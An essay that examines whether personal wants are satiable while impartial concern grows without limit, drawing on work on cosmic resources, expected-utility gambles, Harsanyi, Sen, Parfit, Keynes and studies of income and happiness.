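# Satiable personal wants and unlimited impartial concern in one person

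## Personal wants, impartial concern and how the value of a future is measured

People want things for themselves, and most also want things to go well for others. A self-regarding want is about the person's own life, experience, possessions or standing, such as the want to stay healthy or to own a house by the sea. Impartial concern is the want that things go well, with no extra weight for oneself or for those one is close to. Partial concern, such as wanting one's children or nation to do well because they are one's own, is a third kind, and some wants are hard to classify. Self-regarding wants and impartial concern may respond very differently to wealth. A second house improves a life less than the first did, and a tenth hardly at all, but freeing a tenth village from malaria seems as good as freeing the first.

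A person might have strong wants of both kinds. She would be content with a long, rich life: good health for as long as she cares to live, friends, absorbing work and a comfortable home. She also wants suffering to end everywhere and good lives to exist wherever anyone could live. At present she has far too little money to satisfy either want fully. But suppose she could decide how to use cosmic resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion. Her own long life would need only a small part of one of them, which leaves the question of what she would want for the rest.

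The question could soon matter in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that settling other star systems is feasible and even likely if humanity survives, and that it could begin within decades or even years if AI sets off an explosive industrial expansion. If almost any prosperous future would give people most of what they want, then survival is most of the task. If not, a civilisation could survive and grow rich but still miss most of what it might have had. Satiation is also relevant to conflict. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* includes it among the factors that bring different parties' goals into line when resources expand greatly.

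### How value can grow with resources

A want is satiable if a small part of the resources that could become available would almost fully satisfy it. Suppose someone might one day own a billion dollars, and the first ten million would do 99% of what the whole billion could do for her own life. Her personal wants are then satiable. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), calls such wants "resource-satiable". The qualifier is useful because a want can require few resources and still go unmet. For example, no amount of money guarantees that a particular person will love her back.

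A want is bounded if no amount of resources can raise its value above a fixed limit. For example, suppose *r* galaxies in good use are worth *r*/(1 + *r*) to someone. One galaxy is then worth 0.5, three 0.75 and ninety-nine 0.99, but no number of galaxies is worth as much as 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a want linear if, at large scales, the most value that anyone could get from a stock of resources grows roughly in proportion to that stock. If one galaxy of flourishing is worth 1, twenty billion are worth twenty billion. Some uses of a galaxy can still be better than others. On a small scale, even someone who simply wants as much happiness as possible can see rising or falling returns for practical reasons, such as the gains from specialisation and trade.

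A want is satiable when its ceiling is low compared with what is available. A bounded want may not be satiable, because its ceiling can be so high that it makes no practical difference. If the formula were changed to *r*/(2 trillion + *r*), it would take two trillion galaxies, a hundred times the number within reach, to get halfway to the ceiling. Half of the twenty billion would then provide just over 50% of the value of all of them, almost exactly as for a linear want.

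Diminishing returns are also compatible with value that grows without limit, because they require only that each further unit of resources adds less than the one before. The standard example is the logarithm. If the value of *r* galaxies is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + *r*, value rises by one each time 1 + *r* doubles. The first such increase takes one galaxy, the second takes two more, the third takes four more, and the tenth takes 512 more. The value added by each further galaxy falls towards zero, but any level of value can be reached with enough galaxies.

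| Galaxies in good use (*r*) | Bounded: *r*/(1 + *r*) | Logarithmic: log₂(1 + *r*) | Linear: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,023 | 0.999 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 billion | just under 1 | 34.2 | 20 billion |

The three wants differ most in the row for 1,023 galaxies, about one part in twenty million of the total. That many galaxies provide 99.9% of the attainable value for the bounded want, about 29% for the logarithmic want, and about 0.000005% for the linear want. So a person with a logarithmic want could truthfully say that more resources matter less and less to her, and still lack most of what she wants after the first thousand galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave logarithmic moral views out of their main argument because they think such views combine most of the faults of bounded and linear ones. But a person's wants need not be as tidy as a moral theory,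 so hers could still be logarithmic.

### Reading value off gambles

Unlike galaxies, value has no natural unit, so saying that one future is worth half as much as another requires a definition of "half". Moorhouse and MacAskill take theirs from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized, in which choices between risks show how much things are worth.

The method assigns extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged by the preferences in question. The value of any other future, *F*, is the probability *p* at which a person is indifferent between *F* for certain and a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and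 extinction otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.5, *F* is worth half as much as the best feasible future. If she would not give up *F* for anything less than a 90% chance of the best feasible future, *F* is worth at least 0.9.

The test gives very different results for the three curves if only the number of galaxies matters and having none is equivalent to extinction. Someone with the linear curve is indifferent between ten billion galaxies for certain and a coin toss between all twenty billion and none. Someone with the logarithmic curve would accept about 141,000 for certain instead of the coin toss, and someone with the bounded curve would accept one.

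Value in this sense includes a person's attitude to risk. Someone might believe that every further happy life matters as much as the last and still choose nine billion galaxies for certain over a coin toss for twenty billion. Her preferences are not linear by the gamble test, because someone with linear preferences would take the toss. One could object that the test mixes how good she thinks the outcomes are with how much she dislikes uncertainty. The objection has some force, but the gambles at least tie the numbers to choices she could face, unlike a report of how much something matters to her.

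The method also requires her preferences to meet four conditions. They must be complete, meaning that for any two prospects she prefers one or is indifferent. They must be transitive, meaning that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she prefers *A* to *C*. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two prospects, at the same odds, leaves her preference between them unchanged. Continuity requires that some odds make her indifferent between a middling future and a gamble on the extremes. A person who would refuse any risk of extinction, however tiny, for the sake of a better future violates continuity, so the test cannot produce a number for her.

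Completeness is probably the hardest of these assumptions to accept. Many people would have no answer if asked to rank a quiet, wild Earth against a galaxy full of cities, and it is not obvious that they are mistaken. Forethought, which published the essay, concedes in its annotated edition that completeness is a very substantive assumption and leaves open how much would change if many futures were incomparable.

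Those notes also show that Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to an impartial ranking of futures, not to any individual's preferences. Applying it to one person with wants of her own is legitimate, since von Neumann and Morgenstern built it for preferences. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing it, because someone can think a risky prospect more valuable and still think it wrong to impose the risk on everybody else. Her answers should therefore record which prospect she would rather see come about, not what she thinks she is entitled to do.

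The date of the extinction matters too. In the essay, the losing outcome is near-term extinction, but in a short summary of it, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, it is extinction in a few hundred years. This difference may have little effect on an impartial ranking, but it could have a large effect on a person's, because she would be gambling with her own life and her children's if the extinction would come next year, and mostly with strangers' lives if it would come in three centuries.

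Finally, the scale applies to only one person at a time. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the claims that conscious machines might have to resources, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that utilities of this kind measure the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Two people who each value some future at 0.5 would not necessarily lose equally by missing the best future. Comparing their losses requires a further assumption, but weighing one woman's wish for a long life against her own wish for a good universe does not, because both wishes show up in the same set of choices.

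### Easygoing and fussy preferences

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future on a scale from 0 to 1. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it has at least 90%. The halfway line has no special importance of its own, so going from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

Preferences are easygoing if a wide range of likely futures are mostly great by their standard, and fussy if only a narrow range are. Moorhouse and MacAskill define "likely" by assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. Preferences are fussy if, under those assumptions, the chance of a mostly-great future is less than about 1%.

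Amount is only part of this. A linear want is fussy about scale, because a civilisation has to use most of the reachable galaxies before it gets halfway. But somebody who asks for no more than one planet can be just as fussy if everyone on that planet must share her faith. Easygoing preferences have to be undemanding about scale and also forgiving about how people live. (Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views turn out to be fussy in one way or the other.)

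Moorhouse and MacAskill use as a test case a future they call the common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that harms nobody else, and can choose from many different cultures and communities. Bargaining has replaced war, science still advances, the natural world has recovered, and animals and any non-biological beings suffer very little. This society stays within the solar system. Someone who holds what they label "easygoing liberalism", the view that abundance and individual freedom are basically enough, would consider this future at least mostly great.

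By a linear standard, the common-sense utopia is close to worthless compared with what was possible. It occupies a single star system, and even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would reach only one twenty-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, if the other galaxies were not also put to extremely good use. In an illustration with made-up numbers, Moorhouse and MacAskill value the common-sense utopia at 0.8 on a bounded view and at 0.0001 on an unbounded one. With these numbers, someone with the bounded view would turn down a 79% chance of the best feasible future to keep the common-sense utopia, while someone with the unbounded view would give it up for a one-in-five-thousand chance.

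Most people's instincts are probably nearer to the first. In their summary, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and otherwise ends in extinction. They report that their intuition strongly favours the guarantee, although on reflection they think it is mistaken. But refusing this gamble shows only that the common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best future. To count the utopia as mostly great, a person would have to keep refusing until the chance of the best future reached 50%.

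### What her answer would depend on

Suppose the woman with the long, rich life turns the gamble down. Her refusal could come from her personal wants or from her impartial concern. She may have everything she wants for herself in the common-sense utopia and see little reason to risk it. Or she may be thinking only of strangers, and consider a hundred billion happy people at a time nearly as good as any larger number. We can't tell which from a single figure for the value of a future, and the difference matters for predicting how she would respond to other offers.

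We need to ask separately whether a person's personal wants and her impartial concern have limits, and whether each limit is low enough to matter when twenty billion galaxies are at stake. We also need to ask how the two combine in one set of preferences. That depends on her exchange rate, which is how much impartial good she would accept for giving up a unit of personal good, and on the share of the total value she could attain that comes from each kind of want. That share may be very different from the share of her money she spends on it.

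Hardly anyone has considered what they want for distant galaxies, so an offhand answer may be a poor guide to a person's idealised preferences, the ones she would have after full information and careful thought. Reflection might strengthen or weaken her impartial concern. It might also leave the strength of that concern unchanged but alter what it requires, so that only a universe full of value would satisfy it, rather than just a good world.

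## Which wants are about oneself

A person's choices come from all her wants together, so we have to decide which of them are personal before asking whether the personal ones have a limit. One quick answer is that they all are, because they are hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this answer in connection with psychological egoism, the theory that people only ever pursue their own interest. If self-interest is the satisfaction of all one's preferences, then a soldier who dies to save his comrades acts out of self-interest, because he does what he most wants to do. But so does everyone who acts on purpose, which makes egoism trivially true. Egoists meant to make a claim that observation could refute.

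In *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz separates preferences *of* oneself from preferences *regarding* oneself. All of a woman's wants are hers, but only some are about her own life. How a want began doesn't determine what it is about. Schmidtz thinks people have selfish reasons to start caring about others, because caring gives them more to live for. But this works only if they come to care about others for those others' sake, much as someone might start eating vegetables for her health and end up liking them.

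### Two rankings in one person

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which she actually has, for whatever reason, from her ethical preferences, which she would have on impersonal grounds alone. To adopt this impersonal standpoint, she imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society and asks which society she would choose. Harsanyi thought that people might do this only rarely.

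If there are *n* people, she has a 1/*n* chance of ending up with each one's utility, so her expected utility is everyone's utilities added up and divided by *n*. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a short exposition, quotes his conclusion that rational impersonal preferences must follow this average. Suppose three people have utilities of 9, 5 and 1 in one society and 6 each in another. A selfish woman who knows that she would be the one with 9 prefers the unequal society. Behind the equal chances she prefers the other, because its average is 6 and not 5. (The sums assume that utilities are comparable between people.)

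Harsanyi distinguished between a person's ethical and subjective preferences, each a complete ranking of the same societies, rather than dividing the person's wants into selfish and moral ones. A generous woman's subjective preferences already include her generosity. The impartial concern that matters for her choices is therefore the influence of her ethical ranking on her subjective one. For some people, this influence may be very small.

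Concern for family also counts as personal under this distinction. Heath (1988), a critic of the theory, quotes a passage in which Harsanyi allows personal preferences to give especially high weight to a person's own interests and those of close associates. So a mother who spends everything on her daughter and a man who spends everything on himself can both be acting on purely personal preferences.

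A hundred billion people with a utility of 6 have the same average utility as a population billions of times larger whose members all have 6. Someone who followed the average even when choosing how many people should exist would therefore be completely impartial and yet see no gain in settling a second galaxy whose people also had 6. If she added up utilities instead, every further galaxy would count as much as the last.

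### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) argued that his profession asked too much of a single preference ranking. Economists used it to represent a person's interests and welfare, her view of what should be done, and her actual choices. Sen wrote that anyone with no use for distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool". He also separated two ways in which concern for others can enter a person's behaviour. If hearing about torture makes her sick, her concern is sympathy. If hearing about it leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment.

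Sen called behaviour based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person is pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain, so helping them may also help her. Schmidtz disagrees, arguing that a preference's content determines whether it is egoistic. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) points out that some common descriptions of sympathy leave the sympathetic person's goal open. Her goal may be to make others better off, with feeling better as a side effect, or she may help them in order to feel better. Peacock also argues that even Sen's "egoistic" label doesn't imply that she is trying to maximise her own welfare.

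To separate the two goals, suppose that a cheap, harmless pill would make her forget about the torture, while freeing the prisoners would cost her a month's pay. If she wants only relief, she should take the pill. If she refuses it because the prisoners would still be in their cells, her want is about the prisoners, however sick the news makes her. I suspect that most people who find torture upsetting would refuse the pill, so what Sen calls sympathy is often a sign of concern for others rather than disguised self-interest.

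Commitment isn't the same as impartial concern, though. Sen placed the claims of families, friends, local communities, peer groups and classes between the claims of oneself and the claims of all. A worker whose own job is safe may strike for her colleagues out of commitment but feel nothing comparable for workers in the next town. Sen concluded that we can reject egoism as an account of motives without accepting that people act on a universal morality.

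### Concern that depends on a tie

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called this middle ground self-referential altruism, the term he used to describe common-sense morality in "Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines" (1942). It is altruism because people should care about others for those others' sake, and self-referential because how much they should care depends on how the others are related to them, for example as their parents, children, benefactors or fellow citizens.

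Suppose, for example, that a woman gives a weight of 100 to each unit of her own welfare, 80 to each unit of her son's, 10 to a friend's and 1 to a stranger's. An egoist would give weight only to her own welfare, and a fully impartial person would give everyone's the same weight. This woman would give up one unit of her own welfare to provide two for her son, since 160 is more than 100. But she would not give up one unit for fifty spread among strangers, since their total weight is only 50.

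We can divide her weights into three parts. Her impartial concern is the 1 she gives everyone just for being someone. Her partial concern is the further 79 she gives her son because he is hers, and the further 9 she gives her friend. The remaining 99 she gives herself is self-regarding. Real concern is unlikely to add up so neatly, and the weights might change with how well off each person already is. Still, the division shows how one act can express both partial and impartial concern. When she pays for her son's operation, a small part of her reason would apply equally to any sick child.

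Swapping who benefits can reveal the partial component of a concern. Suppose a scholarship goes to an unrelated boy who will benefit exactly as much as a woman's son would have. An impartial person has no reason to mind, so if the woman is disappointed for her son's sake, her concern is partial.

### When getting what one wants does one no good

Many economists and some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Like the trivial form of egoism, this theory needs to limit which wants count, and philosophers call the difficulty of doing so the problem of scope. Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and, out of sympathy, strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger does recover, but Parfit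 never hears of it. He got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that this made his own life go any better.

Mark Overvold reached the same difficulty by a different argument in "Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice" (1980). To sacrifice herself, a person must know roughly what she will lose, act voluntarily, and pass up an alternative that would have been better for her. But if she acts voluntarily and with full information, she presumably does what she most wants, all things considered. If what she most wants is by definition best for her, no alternative could have been better for her, so nobody could ever sacrifice herself. People can still lose out through ignorance or weakness of will, as a defender of the theory could reply, but these losses are mistakes, and a woman who knowingly gives her life for her sister need not be making one.

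Philosophers have proposed several restrictions to exclude such wants. Parfit considered counting only a person's wants about her own life. The want that the stranger recover doesn't meet this restriction as worded, but almost any want can be reworded to meet it. If Parfit wants *to live in a world where the stranger recovers*, his want mentions his own life, but the rewording doesn't make it any more relevant to his welfare. The restriction still needs an account of what makes a want really about one's life.

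Overvold tried to provide a test for which wants are about oneself. He counted only wants for outcomes that could not occur at a given time unless the person existed at that time. Parfit's want for the stranger to recover fails this test, because the stranger can recover whether or not Parfit is alive. But some wants to sacrifice oneself pass. If someone wants to be the person who holds open the door of a burning building while the others escape, she can't get what she wants without being there. The test also excludes too much. A novelist's wish for readers after her death fails it, and some people think that posthumous success makes a writer's life better.

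Another proposal is that a want counts only if the person knows it has been fulfilled. Parfit never learns of the recovery, so by this rule it does him no good. If a postcard brought him the news, he might enjoy a pleasant morning, but the recovery would hardly become a great benefit to him just because he had once wanted it very much. The opposite problem arises when a wife wants a faithful husband and never discovers that hers has been deceiving her for years. Many people would say her marriage was worse for her than she believed, and a rule that requires knowledge can't explain why.

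A more promising idea is to count only the goals that a person has made her own and worked for. This excludes Parfit's wish for the stranger, because he had done nothing to help. But a campaigner might lose her health and her marriage in a thirty-year struggle to abolish a cruel practice abroad, and finally win. The victory may be good for her to some extent, but if it benefits her in proportion to how much she wanted it, it more than makes up for everything she lost, and we can no longer say that she sacrificed anything.

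None of these restrictions gives a satisfactory account of welfare, but we do not need one to study how one person's wants combine. We only need to know what each want is about. The woman at the door has a self-regarding want because it is about her own conduct, even though getting what she wants will kill her. A want can be about the person who has it without being good for her, and vice versa.

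### An agent with no interests of its own

Writers on AI often imagine a machine whose only final aim is that as many paperclips as possible should exist. It would trade nine paperclips for ten, and it would let somebody melt it down if the metal made more clips than it could have made by continuing to work. We could describe its preferences completely, but it would still be odd to call it selfish, because it cares about its own survival only as a means to more paperclips, or altruistic, because it doesn't want the paperclips for anyone's sake.

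The example suggests that we have to judge which of an agent's wants make up its own interest, because a list of its preferences doesn't tell us. For some agents, the answer may be none. Some human wants are a little like the machine's. A mathematician may want somebody to prove a theorem, no matter who, and a conservationist may want a valley to stay wild even if nobody ever visits it. If they want these things because they think they would make the world better, we can count the wants as impartial concern. But the wants are not for anybody's welfare, so it isn't very useful to ask whether they are selfish or altruistic.

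### Hard cases

A parent's love combines different wants. A mother wants her daughter to flourish, which is partial concern. She also wants to be a good parent and to enjoy her daughter's company, and those wants are about her own life. Suppose she could send the girl to safety abroad but would never hear from her again. Her partial concern favours sending her, but her wish for company counts against it. Parfit describes an exiled parent whose children's lives go badly, without his knowledge, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. He wanted to be a successful parent and was not, so on the view that wants about one's own life count towards one's well-being, this is bad for him too. If a flood had ruined his children's lives instead, he need not have failed as a parent, although his wish for them to do well would still have gone unmet.

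A monument to oneself is much easier to classify. A woman who wants a statue of herself put up after her death clearly has a want about her own standing, even though she won't see the statue and, on Overvold's test, it would do her no good. If the sculptor offered to carve a stranger instead, equally well and in the same square, she would lose interest. Paying for a hospital that will have her name on it is less clear. She can find out what she wants by asking how much less she would give if it didn't have her name on it.

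Wanting many copies of oneself could be self-regarding, partial or impartial. Suppose a person could fill a planet with exact duplicates of her mind. If she regards their lives as a continuation of her own, her want is self-regarding. If she regards them as something like sisters, it is partial. If she wants copies only because she believes that minds like hers get an unusual amount of happiness out of the same energy, it is impartial, and she should accept a different population once someone shows her that it would be happier. Philosophers disagree about whether a duplicate of a person is that person, but the classification depends more on how she thinks of the copies than on who is right.

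A person who wants to outrank a rival wants something about her own standing, though the want necessarily involves someone else. Unlike with most self-regarding wants, she can get what she wants either by rising or by having her rival fall. If she owns ten galaxies and he owns nine, doubling both holdings leaves their ranks unchanged. Growth in the total therefore satisfies the want only if her position improves, whether or not wants for rank have a limit.

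The hardest case may be the wish to be the one who helps. The economist James Andreoni modeled this wish in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In his model, a donor's utility depends on her own consumption, the total amount that a good cause receives, and the size of her own gift. The size of her gift matters because of what Andreoni called the warm glow of giving. A pure altruist cares only about her consumption and the total. A donor who gives only for the warm glow cares about her consumption and her gift, but not about the total. Andreoni's impure altruist cares about all three.

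Under the model, pure altruists and donors who also want the warm glow respond differently to a tax that funds the same cause. Suppose a woman gives \$100 to a clinic that gets \$900 from other sources. The government then taxes her \$30 and passes it on to the clinic. If she is a pure altruist, she will reduce her gift to \$70. The clinic still has \$1,000 and she still has the same amount to spend on herself, so everything she cares about is unchanged. If she also wants the warm glow, giving less is a loss to her, and she will normally cut her gift by less than \$30. We can't tell the two kinds of donor apart by how much they give in total, because both can give the same amount before the tax.

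Wanting a warm glow is self-regarding, because the woman wants to have played a part in the good that happens. If someone else paid for every clinic the world needs, a pure altruist would be delighted, but a woman who wanted only the glow would have lost her opportunity to feel it. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, since few people would get a glow from funding a clinic they thought useless. Schmidtz accepts mixed motives of this sort. In his example, Robin Hood acts to help the poor, to make himself look good and to hurt the rich, so his action is altruistic as well as self-serving and vicious.

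### What a want is about and how it grows

Self-regarding wants can be either satiable or linear, and so can impartial ones.

| | Satiable | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-regarding** | To live a long, healthy life in a comfortable home | To have as many copies of oneself as possible, each counting as much as the last |
| **Impartial** | That at least one flourishing civilisation should exist, whoever belongs to it | That there should be as many happy lives as possible, whoever lives them |

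The wants in the table are only possible ones, and some may be rare or may not survive reflection. The table also leaves out wants that grow in other ways, such as logarithmically. Even so, these examples show that whether a want is selfish doesn't determine how much it takes to satisfy, though people often assume it does. A woman's concern for others may be unselfish but limited, because the existence of one good civilisation might be all that she impartially wants. A selfish want may also take a lot of resources to satisfy.

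Partial concern is not in the table, but it too can be satiable or unlimited. A mother who wants her two children to have everything they could use could be satisfied with a small fraction of the available galaxies. But people can also have ties to groups of any size. A nationalist may want as many of her own people as possible to live and prosper, and a founder may want as many descendants as possible. Each further galaxy would have room for more of them.

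Any study that sorts wants into "for herself" and "for others" has to classify the nationalist's want as one or the other. If it is classified as "for herself", as Harsanyi's grouping of close associates with personal interests might suggest, her personal wants will look insatiable even if she lives in two rooms and wants nothing more for her own use. If it is classified as "for others", she will look like someone with unlimited impartial concern. She could honestly tell an interviewer that she wants good done for other people without limit, yet she may well choose one galaxy settled by her own nation over a thousand settled equally happily by foreigners.

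## Whether the desire for one's own good can be satisfied

The nationalist in her two rooms seems to have enough for herself. That could mean that spending more on her this year would not improve the year for her. It could mean that the total welfare in her life has a limit, however long and rich her life is. Or it could mean that she has stopped wanting more for herself. People often slip from one of these claims to another when they argue about whether money satisfies us, although none implies the next.

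Suppose no year of a woman's life can be worth more than 10 to her, however much she spends on it. If she lives for 80 years, her life is worth at most 800. If medicine keeps her healthy for 8,000 years and the later years count as much as the earlier ones, it can be worth 80,000. So limiting the value of each year doesn't limit the value of her whole life, unless something also limits the number of years or makes the later ones count for less.

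A limit on how well her life can go would not determine what she wants either. She might be as well off as anyone can be and still want a taller statue of herself or a bigger estate than her cousin's. She could also stop wanting more before she reached that limit. A contented hermit, for example, may want nothing more even though he would benefit from a warm coat and dental care.

### Absolute needs, relative needs and moderation

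The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known case for satiation in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, from relative needs, which they feel only if meeting those needs puts them above others. Keynes thought that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. But he expected absolute needs to be met fairly soon, perhaps sooner than anyone realised, and imagined three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work.

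Keynes, however, meant by "satisfied" only that people would "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". Someone who gives up overtime to go fishing has decided that the extra pay isn't worth her evenings, but she would still take the money if she didn't have to work for it. If machines did all the work of settling other galaxies, she might get the resources with almost no effort, and the question would be whether she had any use for them at all.

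Incomes in Britain and the United States have since risen about as much as Keynes expected, but full-time employees there still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. Relative needs may be part of the reason. Skidelsky argues in *How Much Is Enough* that richer societies are likely to become more acquisitive as relative wants gain power. People also want things that nobody had invented in 1930, they pay a lot for housing, and some of them like their jobs. The long working week is evidence against satiation at several times the income of 1930, but it is little evidence about whether people would be satiated at a million times that income.

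Keynes also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself.

The philosopher Michael Slote went further in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), where he defended people who stop even when more would be free and would do them good. In one of his examples, a woman at her desk in the afternoon has had a good lunch and isn't hungry, but she would enjoy a snack from the refrigerator beside her. She leaves it there because she is fine as she is, not because of her diet or the effort of reaching for it. Slote thought this wasn't irrational.

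Critics reply that Slote's moderate person needs a reason to turn down a free benefit. If her reason is that she dislikes being greedy, or takes some pride in needing little, then leaving the snack was better for her after all, and she was not turning down a benefit. Whether or not she is rational, she has not reached a ceiling of welfare, since by her own account the snack would have made her afternoon slightly better. And Slote shows only that people may stop once they have enough. On his view, someone who prefers to go on is not making a mistake.

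### A formula with and without a ceiling

Economists usually describe the falling value of money with a formula called constant relative risk aversion. It gives the utility of consuming an amount *c* in a given period as

*u*(*c*) = (*c*¹⁻ᵞ − 1)/(1 − γ) when γ is not 1, and *u*(*c*) = ln *c* when γ is 1.

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of some starting level, such as what a comfortable person consumes today. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling consumption divides the value of a further dollar by 2ᵞ, so a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The formula gets its name because a person who follows it is equally willing to gamble a given share of her consumption, say a tenth, however rich she is.

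When γ is above 1, the term *c*¹⁻ᵞ shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, and utility approaches 1/(γ − 1) without ever reaching it. When γ is exactly 1, utility is logarithmic and rises without limit, and when γ is below 1 it does so faster. A tiny change in γ can therefore determine whether a ceiling exists. But a distant ceiling may make little practical difference, so we need to know how far away it is. Dividing utility by its ceiling gives 1 − *c*¹⁻ᵞ, the share of the total possible gain that a person gets by consuming *c* times the starting level.

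| γ | Consumption needed for half the possible gain | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times today's | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.26 | 14 times | 7,000 times | 49 million times |
| 1.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times | 10⁴⁰ times |
| 1 or less | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated the value of 1.26 in "The Marginal Utility of Income" (2008) from surveys of happiness and life satisfaction in more than fifty countries. Raj Chetty (2006) argued from how people's working hours respond to their wages that γ is below 2 and may well be about 1. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) combined about a thousand estimates from studies of how people spread their consumption over time. After correcting for the selective publication of striking results, they put the average at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

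These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for whether there is a ceiling. They also come from people with ordinary incomes, and the formula assumes that γ is the same at every level of wealth. γ could instead rise as people run out of things to buy, or fall if new technology gives them better things to buy.

Economists also tend to apply the formula to each year separately and add up the results. Even a γ of 2 then limits only what a person can gain within any one year, and she could still gain without limit by living more years.

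### What the income studies found

Most of the evidence that money stops helping comes from surveys of income and happiness. These surveys are about the quality of people's days, so they bear on the claim about a single year much more than on the other two.

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives as a whole and answered yes or no to whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day. Life ratings kept rising with income, but daily feelings improved only up to about \$75,000 a year, the midpoint of an income band from \$60,000 to \$90,000. Average feelings did not differ significantly between the two bands above that one.

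A yes-or-no question can't record improvement in someone who already answers yes. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above \$75,000 per year*, points out that well over 80% of the better-off respondents in such data had already given the most positive answer. For his own study, he signalled people's phones at random moments and asked how they felt, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Their well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to \$80,000 and 0.110 above that.

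Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they had disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the phone data, looking separately at unhappy, middling and happy people within each income band. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 up to \$100,000 and a statistically insignificant 0.34 above it. In the middle of the distribution, happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income throughout, and among the happiest 30% the rise became steeper above \$100,000. The plateau therefore exists only for roughly the unhappiest fifth. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that a high income does not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

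All these effects are small. The median happiness of people with household incomes of \$15,000 and \$250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. If the pattern continued, a millionfold increase, or twenty doublings, would add about 25 points. In the earlier Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

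A straight line against the logarithm of income looks like the curve with γ at 1, which has no ceiling. A curve with γ at 1.05 has a ceiling, but its slope on the same graph would fall by only 13% between \$15,000 and \$250,000, which surveys could easily miss. The response scale also has its own ceiling, because nobody can report feeling better than "Very good".

Other evidence is mixed. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* (2022) cites analyses of an American time-use survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which follows 33 European countries over time, reports that both people's feelings and their life satisfaction improve with economic development, though it does not claim to show causation. Lotteries can show causation, since chance decides who wins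 how much. In *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini studied 3,362 players with \$277 million in prizes between them. They estimated that a \$100,000 prize raised long-run life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a clear but small effect.

Few of these surveys include many very rich people. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note in *The Happiness of Millionaires* that only 0.67% of respondents in the much-used Socio-Economic Panel had more than \$120,000. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) tried to address this by comparing 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. The wealthy groups were substantially happier. The comparison is suggestive, but the technology site Xataka On reports that Killingsworth published it himself, without peer review.

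### Why these findings do not extend to cosmic wealth

*Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* (2023) estimates that the benefit of extra income shrinks but always stays positive. No survey could show that this continues indefinitely, because nobody has ever had more than a minute fraction of the wealth that claim covers.

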